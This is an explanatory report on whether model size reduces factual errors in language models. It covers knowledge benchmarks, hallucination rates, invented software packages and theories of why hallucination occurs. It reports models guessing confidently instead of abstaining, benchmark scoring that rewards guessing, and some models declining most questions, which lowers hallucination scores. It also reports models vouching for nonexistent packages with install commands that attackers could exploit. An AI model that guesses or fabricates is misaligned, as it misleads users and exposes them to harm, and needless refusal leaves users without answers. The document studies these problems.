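Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller reference model had answered them correctly where a larger one had failed. Such questions are often ambiguous, but removing them also makes accuracy follow size more closely than it would on an unfiltered set. The relationship does not depend on this filter, however. On OpenAI's SimpleQA, size explains 90% of the variation in scores among the ten open models with published results.

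### Skills shrink, facts do not

Small models have become much better at reasoning. According to the "Densing Law", the ability that developers can fit into a given number of parameters has doubled about every three and a half months. If the same were true of facts, a buyer could wait a year and get a large model's knowledge at a small model's price.

Li tested this on 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. He estimated how much accuracy rose per month among models of the same size, and did the same for four established tests.

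| Test | What it mainly measures | Models | Percentage points gained per month at the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Reasoning about advanced science | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge, multiple choice | 30 | 0.58 |
| Li's test | Obscure facts | 100 | 0.13 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 |

The Densing Law would predict a gain of 1.29 points per month on Li's test, but the measured gain was 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li's explanation is that better training can shorten a model's representation of a skill but not of an arbitrary year.

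The data show no measurable gain. They rule out progress as rapid as that seen in reasoning, but not a slow improvement in how well models store facts. The 95% confidence interval reaches up to 0.33 points per month, or about 4 points a year, the same gain as nearly doubling a model's size.

This finding held up under a critical re-analysis. Li produced the first version of the paper in about four days, largely with AI agents. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that its code did not calculate scores as its text described and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. They repeated the time-trend analysis with both scoring methods, and with adjustments for differences between developers and between model families. The trend stayed close to zero every time. Li has since changed the scoring and removed 89 faulty questions,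 and the figures here come from the revised version.

### Total and active parameters

DeepSeek V4 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. Among the 41 models of this type in Li's data, the total parameter count explains 67% of the variation in accuracy, while the active parameter count explains 41%. This makes sense if the facts are spread over all the experts, including those not used for a given token.

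The contrast between total and active parameters is probably smaller than it looks. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that most of these models have between 10 billion and 40 billion active parameters, and a measure that varies so little cannot explain much. They used the first version of the data to test how well each count predicted a model left out of the fit, and the active count did only about 13% worse than the total.

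In a controlled experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li trained mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts, which used 8.8% of their parameters at a time. Their capacity for facts was only 1.3 times lower than that of dense models with the same total number of parameters. If capacity depended only on the active parameters, it would have been about 11 times lower. A developer can therefore add room for facts without a matching increase in computation per token, although the extra parameters still take up memory.

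### What could overturn the pattern

In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) trained a model with 110 million parameters on a version of Wikipedia pruned to leave fewer facts and make their frequencies more even. It memorised 1.3 times as many facts about people, places and other entities as the same model trained in the usual way, and matched a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full text. This comes close to the clearest counterexample to the claim that larger models know more facts, which would be a small model that recalled obscure facts as well as models ten times its size, without web search.

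This is consistent with the limit on storage. Ye and colleagues show that when the training text holds more information than a model can store, the model stores less than its capacity, and pruning the text increases the amount it stores. The gain also comes from choosing which facts to leave out. Size is therefore not the only way to improve recall, and a developer who selected data well could beat the trend among today's open models. It is unknown whether the method works at a thousand times the size.

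In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to test separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can recall it when asked. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the answer and checked whether it could supply the answer. To test recall, they asked about the same fact in four ways, two of which gave the detail and asked for the subject.

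GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the Wikipedia facts tested, but without reasoning first, they could not reliably recall between a quarter and a third of them. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read pages and 99.5% of those from the most-read pages, but it could recall only 63% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 85% of the popular ones. Storing more Wikipedia facts would therefore help the leading models very little.

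Size still mattered a great deal among smaller models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. At an estimated 2 bits per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model can hold several times the content of Wikipedia, so the larger Gemma was evidently far below its theoretical capacity. Wikipedia is also a favourable case, since developers value it as training text and its facts are relatively prominent. The rarest facts in Li's test are much harder to find in any model.

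### How far the results apply to closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders cannot place them on these curves. Li tried to estimate the sizes from the models' accuracy. His first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, which Sturb and LawrenceC's corrections reduced to about 1.5 trillion. The revised version gives 4.7 trillion, with a range from 1.5 to 15 trillion. Only two of the open model lines used in the fit reach 1 trillion parameters, so the upper end of the curve is poorly supported. In a reply to Sturb and LawrenceC, Li conceded that the method cannot yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

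Closed models probably also gain knowledge with size, since they are built on the same principles and are subject to the same storage limits. The rate is much less certain. Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy of 68% on AA-Omniscience, for instance, could reflect more parameters, better training text or both.

Post-training further complicates the comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 73% of Li's questions correctly, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, answered only 51% correctly. On the fifth tier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to answer 15% of the questions and Sonnet 4 declined 85%. Sonnet 4 may well have stored as many facts as its predecessor, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model lacks a fact or declines to state it.

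## Do larger models make fewer false statements?

Larger models usually give fewer wrong answers because they store more factual information, but they are not consistently better at declining to answer when they lack that information. Greater size helps a good deal with ordinary factual questions and questions about well-known impossibilities, but much less with requests about things that sound real but do not exist.

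### Accuracy follows size, guessing does not

Among open-weight models on AA-Omniscience, accuracy rises clearly with the number of parameters, as it does in the studies of recall. Jackson and colleagues found no such pattern for the hallucination rate, and size alone did not predict the net score. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 had a better net score than other models of similar or greater size. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B beat larger versions of Kimi K2 at launch because its hallucination rate of 51% was among the lowest measured.

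In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, one of the smallest models on the market, had the lowest hallucination rate on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard, at 1%. A model can reach a rate that low by declining to answer nearly every prompt.

The worry that larger models are less reliable predates this benchmark. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) made it widely known. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) cites that paper as evidence that larger models became more capable but gave confident wrong answers. As the *Nature* paper's title indicates, the models were not only larger but also more heavily trained to follow instructions. A model trained to always be helpful will attempt questions that a less trained one would have avoided, whatever its size.

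Developers have since shown that the two do not always occur together. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, while Gemini 4 Carbon now has a rate of 11% on Artificial Analysis' revised question set. The tendency that Zhou and colleagues described persists, however. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model Artificial Analysis had tested, but it still gave wrong answers to 86% of the questions it did not answer correctly.

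### Five models in mid-2026

*Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, June 2026), a blog post by the developer Oliver Shrimpton, lists the hallucination rates of five leading models: 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. Shrimpton argues that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 are so large that they never learned to answer "I don't know".

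Published sources support four of the five rates. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) gives the first, and its *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) gives the last. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reported the same 86% for GPT-5.5. It also reported that Claude Opus 5's rate was 50%, 14 points higher than Opus 4.8's, so Opus 4.8's rate was 36%.

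Two sources give different figures for Fable 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported 55%, from the evaluator's launch chart, and by September Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 63.6%. The table uses the September figure. "About" marks numbers calculated from the published ones.

| | Parameters | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Wrong-answer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
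| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 94% | about 43% | about 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | undisclosed | 86% | 57% | about 37% |
| Claude Fable 5 | undisclosed | 64% | 65% | about 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | undisclosed | 36% | at most about 51% | at least about 18% |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 28% | 25% | about 21% |

The best net score of any model before Fable 5 was 33, so Opus 4.8 cannot have scored higher. The limits for Opus 4.8 follow from this maximum.

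Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 gave wrong answers to almost the same share of questions, although Fable's hallucination rate was more than twice as high. Out of 100 questions, Fable answered 65 correctly and 22 wrongly, while GLM-5.2 answered 25 correctly and 21 wrongly. Choosing GLM-5.2 solely for its lower hallucination rate would therefore mean 40 fewer correct answers and only one fewer wrong answer. The uncertainty about Fable's rate hardly affects this comparison. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a net score of 40 for Fable at launch, and combining that score with a hallucination rate of either 48% or 55% gives a wrong-answer share of about 20% or 21%.

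Shrimpton's explanation doesn't fit the figures well. Three of the five developers don't disclose their models' sizes, so only DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 can support it. A third open model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, counts against it because it has a hallucination rate of 96% with only 284 billion parameters, well under half as many as GLM-5.2. It also guesses slightly more than the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro. The company that trained a model seems to matter far more than the model's size.

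### How wrong answers fall while guessing stays the same

Suppose a model guesses wrongly on 90% of the questions it can't get right and declines to answer the others. If it answers 20% of all questions correctly, it answers 72% wrongly. If a larger version answers 60% correctly and still guesses wrongly on 90% of the rest, it answers 36% wrongly. Both models have a hallucination rate of 90%, but the larger one makes half as many false statements.

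DeepSeek's two models come close to this case. V4 Pro has 5.6 times as many parameters as V4 Flash. Its accuracy is about 43%, compared with 37% for V4 Flash, and its wrong-answer share is about 53%, compared with 60%. Most of that 7-point drop comes from V4 Pro's higher accuracy, since the two hallucination rates differ by only 2 points.

Increasing size therefore prevents the most wrong answers in models that guess a lot. In Li's test of obscure facts, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. If the same gain applied here, a model with a hallucination rate of 94% would give about 15 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions after a tenfold increase. A more cautious model, with a rate of 28%, would give only 4 or 5 fewer, because most of its new correct answers would replace abstentions.

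A model that knows more can still give more wrong answers if its hallucination rate also rises. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Its share of wrong answers therefore rose from about 22% to 24%, and the two models' net scores were level. Similarly, in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of questions correctly and Grok 4 only 39%, but Gemini gave slightly more wrong answers, about 41% compared with 39%, because it guessed much more often.

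A developer can also reduce wrong answers without adding parameters. On July 31, 2026, DeepSeek released a retrained V4 Flash with the same 284 billion parameters and 37% accuracy as the earlier version. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured its hallucination rate at 84%, so the share of wrong answers fell from 60% to about 53%, the same as V4 Pro's. V4 Pro still answers more questions correctly, but retraining reduced wrong answers as much as multiplying the parameters by 5.6 did.

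### Requests for things that do not exist

AA-Omniscience contains only questions that have an answer. People also ask about things that don't exist, often without realising it, and the model then has no fact to recall. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) studied this in programming in *Refusing the Impossible*. They wrote 270 requests that no program can satisfy and 91 solvable ones that differ only slightly, and gave them to 17 open-weight models with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters.

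Some of the requests are theoretically impossible, such as one for a program that counts the distinct items in a stream exactly, using the same amount of memory however many items there are. Others refer to something plausible that does not exist, such as an invented software package. The study counts a reply as a hallucination if its code relies on something that does not exist or cannot be true, even if the reply also mentions the problem. Replies that mention the problem but still supply the code make up 19% of the hallucinations. The hallucination rate is the share of all requests that result in a hallucination.

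| Size of model | Theoretically impossible | Plausible but nonexistent | Nonexistent npm and Rust packages only | Solvable requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% | about 11% |
| 14 to 32 billion (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% | 2–3% |
| 80 billion or more (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% | 2–3% |

The last column averages the published results for each model. It may be the most reassuring column for everyday use, since most requests can be satisfied. On such requests, models with more than 7 billion parameters rarely invented anything, and those above 80 billion did no better than the middle group.

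Larger models did much better than smaller ones on theoretical impossibilities, but only slightly better on nonexistent packages in npm, the main public registry for JavaScript, or in its Rust counterpart. A plausible reason is that programmers often write about famous theoretical limits, so a larger model has more chance to learn them, whereas nobody writes about a package that was never published. To recognize that a package doesn't exist, a model would need something like a complete list of those that do, or a tendency to flag names that weren't in its training data.

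The 17 models caught a misspelled package name 86% of the time but accepted a correctly spelled, fictional npm package 94% of the time. When one request asked for help with dotenv-vault-lite, which does not exist, 16 of the 17 models treated it as real. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest of them, supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Such answers are dangerous because an attacker can register the fictional name and wait for someone to run the command.

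Models also hallucinated more often on requests worded as a task for internal documentation (64%) than on those worded as a learner's question (43%). Differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in outcomes and differences between models explained 15%, so buying a better model addresses the smaller of the two influences.

The table probably overstates the effect of size. All four of the smallest models date from 2023 or 2024, and all five of the largest from 2025 or 2026, so the larger models also had newer training. Dasu and colleagues ran the twelve models of up to 32 billion parameters compressed to 4 bits per parameter, and the five larger ones at full precision. Allen-Zhu and Li showed that compression to 4 bits can make a model lose facts.

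Comparing models from one family avoids some of these problems, but the results differ between families. OpenAI's gpt-oss comes in two sizes, 21 billion and 117 billion parameters, with otherwise much the same training. Both hallucinated on 46% of the impossible requests. The larger model hallucinated slightly less on theory (26% against 30%) but no less on plausible inventions (80% against 79%). Dasu and colleagues call this their cleanest comparison. But between two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, both from 2024 and both compressed, the hallucination rate fell from 69% at 7 billion parameters to 37% at 32 billion.

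One difference between the pairs is that the gpt-oss models are mixture-of-experts models, and the larger uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token, compared with 3.6 billion for the smaller. That could help explain why they tie, but using few parameters per token doesn't always mean a high hallucination rate. Qwen3-Coder-Next uses just 3 billion and had the second-lowest rate, 27%. Size can evidently help, but a buyer can't count on it. DeepSeek-V3.2, with 671 billion parameters, hallucinated on 53% of the impossible requests, including every request for nonexistent npm and Rust packages, while Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion, hallucinated on 29% overall.

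Only MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, did much better on invented names, and it still treated them as real in half of the npm and Rust requests. Its reasoning was also so long that it reached its limit of 16,384 tokens before answering 28 of the 361 requests, including eight that were solvable.

The study includes none of the leading closed models and uses requests built from templates, so its percentages don't estimate how often programmers encounter these errors at work. The contrast between famous impossibilities and unknown names is more likely to hold outside the study. Whatever the size of the model, software that looks up each package name in the registry can catch the most dangerous of these errors. It can't catch false descriptions of real code, which account for 43% of the hallucinations.

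### Long answers

In a long answer, each claim builds on the text before it, so an early error can lead to others. Chakrabarti tested this on 11 models from the Qwen3, OLMo and Llama families, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models wrote long answers without searching or reasoning first. The largest of the three prompt sets, LongFact++, covers 401 topics. For this set, a version of Claude with web search split each answer into single claims and marked which ones it could support.

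Chakrabarti's conclusion is in the title, *Reliability Scales Inversely*: larger models start out more accurate but get worse faster as the answer goes on. "Faster" here is relative to where each model starts. Multiplying the starting rate by the relative rise gives an estimate of the rate at the end, and these are the results for Qwen3 on LongFact++:

| Parameters | False claims at the start | Relative rise by the end | False claims at the end | Rise in percentage points |
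|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 14% | about 72% | 9 |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 49% | about 57% | 19 |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 87% | about 49% | 23 |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 97% | about 42% | 20 |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82% | about 34% | 15 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 153% | about 28% | 17 |

The relative rise in the rate of false claims from the start of an answer to the end is about eleven times as large for the biggest model as for the smallest. But the biggest model makes fewer false claims at both points, and its last claims are more reliable than the first claims of the two smallest models. In the OLMo and Llama families, the larger model also makes fewer false claims at both points on these prompts. The start and end rates are estimated from a fitted curve rather than counted directly. The average over whole answers doesn't depend on that curve, and it also improves with size,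 from 37% of claims supported in the smallest Qwen3 model to 75% in the largest.

A relative measure also favours weak models. If 63% of a model's claims are false at the start, that rate can rise by at most 59%, to 100%, while a rate that starts at 11% can rise about ninefold. Odds, the number of false claims for each true one, have no upper limit. Chakrabarti's fit implies that the odds of a false claim rise from start to end by a factor of about 1.5 for the smallest Qwen3 model, 2.7 at 4 billion parameters and 3.1 at 32 billion. Larger models deteriorate more, but most of the difference appears by 4 billion parameters.

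Larger models have a less consistent advantage on the other two sets of prompts, which are much smaller. On 64 biographies, Qwen3-14B had 67% of its claims supported and Qwen3-32B had 65%. On 48 subjects from real conversations with chatbots, the figures were 42% and 37%. Qwen3-32B did no better on either set despite having more than twice the parameters, though chance can strongly affect results from samples this small.

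Part of the decline may come from the order in which models present facts. If an answer opens with the best-known facts about a subject, the later claims are harder to get right even without an earlier mistake. Chakrabarti's other results suggest that earlier mistakes also contribute. In answers that contained both true and false claims, Qwen3-8B made a false claim 29% of the time after a true one and 50% of the time after a false one. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the figures were 74% and 80%. One error raises the risk of another much more in the larger model, although that model is less likely to make a false claim in either case.

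In another experiment, Chakrabarti ran a larger model alongside the one writing the answer. Where the two diverged sharply, Chakrabarti adjusted the next-token probabilities to avoid the riskiest choices. This reduced false claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%, which means many of them did not come from a simple lack of knowledge. The method doesn't save money, because it requires running the larger model as well.

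In long answers from Qwen3-32B, about one claim in nine is false at the start and more than one in four at the end. This rise matters to readers as much as the average, because someone who checks only the first paragraph will overestimate the accuracy of the rest.

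## Is hallucination a problem of scale or of the training objective?

Scale and the training objective both contribute to hallucination. Model size and training text limit which facts a model can recall, while later training and scoring largely determine whether it guesses when it can't recall one. The best theory available shows that a pretrained model will make errors about facts missing from its training text, however many parameters it has, but that a model can avoid those errors by declining to answer. Stronger claims that hallucination is inevitable therefore depend on an unusual definition of truth.

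### Four explanations and who holds them

A model that has learned a fact doesn't need to guess it, so a model that had learned nearly every fact should make few errors. OpenAI made this case in February 2025 for GPT-4.5, then its largest chat model. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) credits more computing and data with "a deeper understanding of the world, leading to reduced hallucinations". A comparison in the same announcement supports this. The small reasoning model o3-mini scored 87% on a competition mathematics test, against 37% for GPT-4.5, but it answered only 15% of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly, against 62.5% for GPT-4.5. Skill at reasoning evidently does not make up for missing facts. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because OpenAI also scaled up GPT-4.5's post-training.

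A second explanation is that developers reward models for guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, argue that next-word prediction and accuracy-based tests "inadvertently reward unwarranted guessing". Three of the four did the work at OpenAI, so they know how a leading developer works, but they may also have a reason to put part of the blame on other people's benchmarks. Raza Habib, a former Google researcher, gave a similar explanation to Fortune (2024). He said that models' confidence matches their accuracy surprisingly well after pretraining, but "we then train them on human preferences and undo this". His diagnosis may be right, but his forecast of a solution within a year was wrong. A year later, OpenAI released o4-mini, which answered three-quarters of the SimpleQA questions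 wrongly.

Others think the problem has no solution. O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt …*, reported for the Associated Press that some specialists doubted hallucination would ever be fixed. The headline included the words "This isn't fixable". Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, made the mathematical claim that "it is impossible to eliminate hallucination in LLMs".

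The fourth explanation is that some errors arise while a model is writing, even about facts it has stored. Fewer people defend this as a complete theory, but it accounts for some errors that the other three don't explain.

### How a text generator becomes a classifier

Kalai and colleagues argue that a pretrained model would make errors even in an idealised case where its training text contained none. Two imaginary models would avoid errors: one that had read unlimited text and reproduced its patterns perfectly, and one that answered "I don't know" to everything. To show why a real pretrained model resembles neither, they link the task of writing true statements to the easier task of recognising them.

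1. Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. "There are 2 D's in LADDER" belongs in V and "There are 3 L's in SPELL" belongs in E. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each set.
2. Build a test in which half the items come from the training text and half are errors picked at random from E. The task is to label each item valid or invalid.
3. Use the language model as the classifier. It assigns every text a probability of writing it. If that probability is above 1/|E|, label the text valid, and otherwise label it invalid.
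4. Compare two rates: err, the probability that the model writes an error, and err_iiv, the share of test items it mislabels. (The letters stand for "is it valid".)

Theorem 1 of the paper relates the two:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

The term |V| / |E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model writes texts that it rates above the threshold and how often such texts occur in the training text.

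The factor of two comes from the two ways the classifier can go wrong. It may accept a false statement, which happens when the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model writes it more than twice as often as it appears in the test.

The classifier may also reject a true statement because the model gives it a low probability. Suppose such statements make up 10% of the training text and therefore 5% of the test. If δ is near zero, about 10% of what the model writes must also be statements it rates low. True statements can fill only a little of that 10%, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be false.

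The theorem's lower bound can be very close to the true error rate. Suppose, ignoring abstention, that a model must give the birthday of someone its training text never mentions. There is one valid answer and there are 364 errors. With no information about the date, the model gives each one a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every date invalid. This misclassifies all the valid items in the test and none of the errors, so err_iiv is one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The true rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

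### Facts that appear only once

To estimate how many such unknown birthdays there are, Kalai and colleagues use a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If a fifth of the items in a large sample appear only once, the chance that the next item will be new is also about a fifth.

Their "singleton rate", sr, applies this to facts. It is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

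The formal definition of the singleton rate divides the number of people mentioned once by the total number of mentions, not the number of people. If 200 of 1,000 birthday mentions belong to people mentioned once, and the other 800 belong to 50 celebrities mentioned 16 times each, the singleton rate is 20%, although 200 of the 250 people are singletons. The analysis assumes that questions follow the same pattern, so most are about celebrities. If users asked more often about obscure people, the error rate would be higher.

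The other is that the errors in the bound come from questions about people the text never mentions. We estimate the share of such questions from the 200 people it mentions once. The model could memorise all 200 of those birthdays and the bound would still hold. Real models also forget many facts that appear only a few times in their training text, which adds errors beyond the bound.

"At least about 20%" leaves out some corrections. For N training examples and |E| wrong answers to each question, the full statement, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

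err ≥ sr − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Kalai and colleagues also prove that an efficient method with δ = 0 can come close to this minimum. With sr at 20%, |E| at 364 and δ at zero, the two formulas give these limits:

| Training examples about birthdays | Error rate is at least | A good method can keep it below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

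The guarantee is weak with a million examples and would be empty with ten thousand. It approaches 20% only for very large bodies of text. The theorem also assumes that every fact is random and independent of the others, as birthdays nearly are. But a model can often guess a person's native language from their name and nationality without having read it. Miao and Kearns later tested the relationship empirically, and Kalai and colleagues report that the results largely support it.

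An earlier version of the theory, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, counted a statement as a fact only if it could occur in the source of the training documents (*Innovation*, 2026). By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote a true sentence that Wikipedia lacks. The *Nature* paper avoids this problem by classifying texts as valid or erroneous.

### What more parameters can and cannot fix

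The singleton bound applies to "any algorithm" that learns from the N examples, and it does not depend on the number of parameters. A model with a trillion parameters therefore has the same lower bound as one with a billion if both are trained on the same text and δ is small for both.

Model size matters for a different source of error, which Kalai and colleagues call a poor model. The training text contains what is needed, but the network can't represent it well. Their example is the trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicted each word from the previous two. Whether the sentence is "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same words beginning with "He", a trigram model uses only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. No amount of training text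 would help, but a model that used the whole sentence could get both right.

Invented references belong under this heading too. Authors publicise their work, so most papers appear in many places and the singleton rate for references should be low. The bound therefore predicts few errors, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. This fits Smith and colleagues' finding that larger models recalled references much better than smaller ones.

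Their account of interference also suggests roughly why the gains come slowly. The noise that obscures a fact shrinks only with the square root of the number of independent directions available to store facts. If that number grew in proportion to the parameters, a tenfold increase in size would cut the noise by 68%. If it grew only with the width of the network, as one estimate assumes, the cut would be about 37%. Reducing the noise would not help a model recall a fact that never appeared in training, because there is no signal to recover.

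| Why the model lacks the answer | Example | Do more parameters help? |
|---|---|---|
| The training text does not contain it | An unlisted birthday | No |
| The network stores it poorly | A reference to a published paper | Yes |
| The network reads text in unsuitable units | Counting the letters in a word | Not much; spelling the word out does |
| The computation is too hard | Decrypting a message without the key | No |

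The third row accounts for a well-known error in counting letters. DeepSeek-V3 replied "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, according to the 2025 preprint of the *Nature* paper from OpenAI. The model reads the word as pieces such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

"Scale" can also mean more training text, which lowers the singleton rate, although each new document adds new one-off facts as well as repeating old ones. Smith and colleagues estimated how steeply the frequency of scholarly topics declines from the most common to the rarest. If facts in general followed the same curve, ten times as much text would reduce the singleton rate by about a third, from 20% to 13%. The curve varies considerably between fields, so this is a rough guide at best, but it suggests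 that more training text would keep reducing these errors without eliminating them.

In its public summary of the research, OpenAI argues that accuracy in real use will never reach 100%, whatever a model's size or access to search, because some questions have no answer that anyone can determine. A model asked such a question can only abstain or make something up. OpenAI concedes that some models approach 100% on simple tests such as SimpleQA, where they therefore have little chance to hallucinate.

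### Why the bound stops at pretraining

The argument depends on δ being small, which it usually is in pretraining. Pretraining lowers cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to the training text. If high-rated statements were more common in the model's output than in the training text, scaling their probabilities down slightly would lower the loss, so training would tend to make that adjustment. δ is the slope of the loss with respect to this scaling, so it approaches zero as training converges.

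Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration. It means that the model's output matches the training text in one respect, which doesn't require knowledge. A model that gave every possible text the same probability would have a δ of zero. Pretrained models also tend to be well calibrated in the ordinary sense, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. The preprint reproduces OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy but did so less well after reinforcement learning. Those results support Habib's remark about human preferences, at least for one model.

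A finished chatbot doesn't need a small δ. In the unknown birthday example, suppose the training text always gives a date while the model always replies "I don't know". The model puts all its probability on a reply that the text never contains, so δ is 1. The right-hand side of the theorem is then negative, and the bound permits an error rate of zero. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model that doesn't hallucinate "should be poorly calibrated" in this technical sense. It can still be well calibrated in the ordinary sense, by answering when it is likely to be right and abstaining otherwise.

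Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, who wrote the paper with three OpenAI researchers, said in a December 2025 talk that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. That would not necessarily require a large model. In OpenAI's example of a question in Māori, a small model with no knowledge of the language can answer "I don't know", while a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

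In this account, hallucination persists after post-training because accuracy tests reward guessing over abstaining. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing always has the higher expected score, however uncertain the model is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave essentially no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave very little.

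The argument about scoring is weaker than the one about pretraining. It can be proved mathematically that guessing raises the score, but not how far developers let such scores shape their models. GLM-5.2, which has a hallucination rate of 28%, declines most of the questions it can't answer, although its developer, Z.ai, competes on the same leaderboards as everyone else. A developer can evidently resist the incentive to reward guessing. Changing the scoring, as Kalai and colleagues tried to do, is a matter of training for caution, not of scale.

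### The proof that hallucination is inevitable

Xu and colleagues treat a language model as a computable function, a procedure a computer could carry out, that takes a question and returns an answer. They represent the truth as another computable function, which returns the one correct answer to each question, and define hallucination as any mismatch between the two. Their proof relies on diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

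List every model, at every stage of its training, as the rows of an endless table, and list every possible question as the columns. Then construct a truth that differs from the first model's answer to the first question, from the second model's answer to the second question, and so on down the diagonal. With three models and yes-or-no questions, it might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
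|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Constructed truth | no | no | yes |

Every model is now wrong about at least one question. To make each model wrong infinitely often, Xu and colleagues define the correct answer to each question so that it differs from the answers of all the models listed up to that point. Each model is then wrong about every question from its own place in the list onwards. The list can include models of any size, with any design and any training text, so changing these does not avoid the result.

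Xu and colleagues give practical examples of tasks that need more computation than a model can perform. One is to list every string of n characters that can be made from two characters, such as a and b. For n = 30, the list has more than a billion entries. Adding layers lets a model do more work, but the work needed doubles with each extra character, so the task soon exceeds what any model of fixed size can do. They argue that adding parameters and data is futile for such tasks.

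The proof is valid, but it establishes less than the paper's title suggests. The truth it constructs depends on the models' answers, so it shows only that no model can be right in every possible world, while people who ask chatbots questions need answers about the actual one. Most of the errors that factual benchmarks count also have little to do with computational difficulty. For example, any computer that has the date on file can easily look up the year a museum opened. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their work doesn't cover hallucinations about problems within a model's abilities, and that the main theorem doesn't apply to a model that can consult outside sources.

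### Two replies to the proof

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the mathematics and prove a slightly stronger version of it, but they object to what people infer from it. A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still almost never be wrong in use. For example, there are infinitely many questions longer than 100,000 characters, but if a model failed only on those and they made up one query in a million, its error rate would be at most one in a million. Suzuki and colleagues prove that with enough good training data, and some knowledge of how long questions tend to be, a suitable method can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small. They conclude that where hallucination is a practical problem, the cause must lie in the data or the algorithm.

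Their reply shows that infinitely many errors need not mean frequent errors, but it is less useful as assurance that errors will be rare in practice. The result assumes nothing about the structure of language or of the truth, so similar questions need not have similar answers. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of just 20 letters and spaces, and the data required could be far beyond anything that exists.

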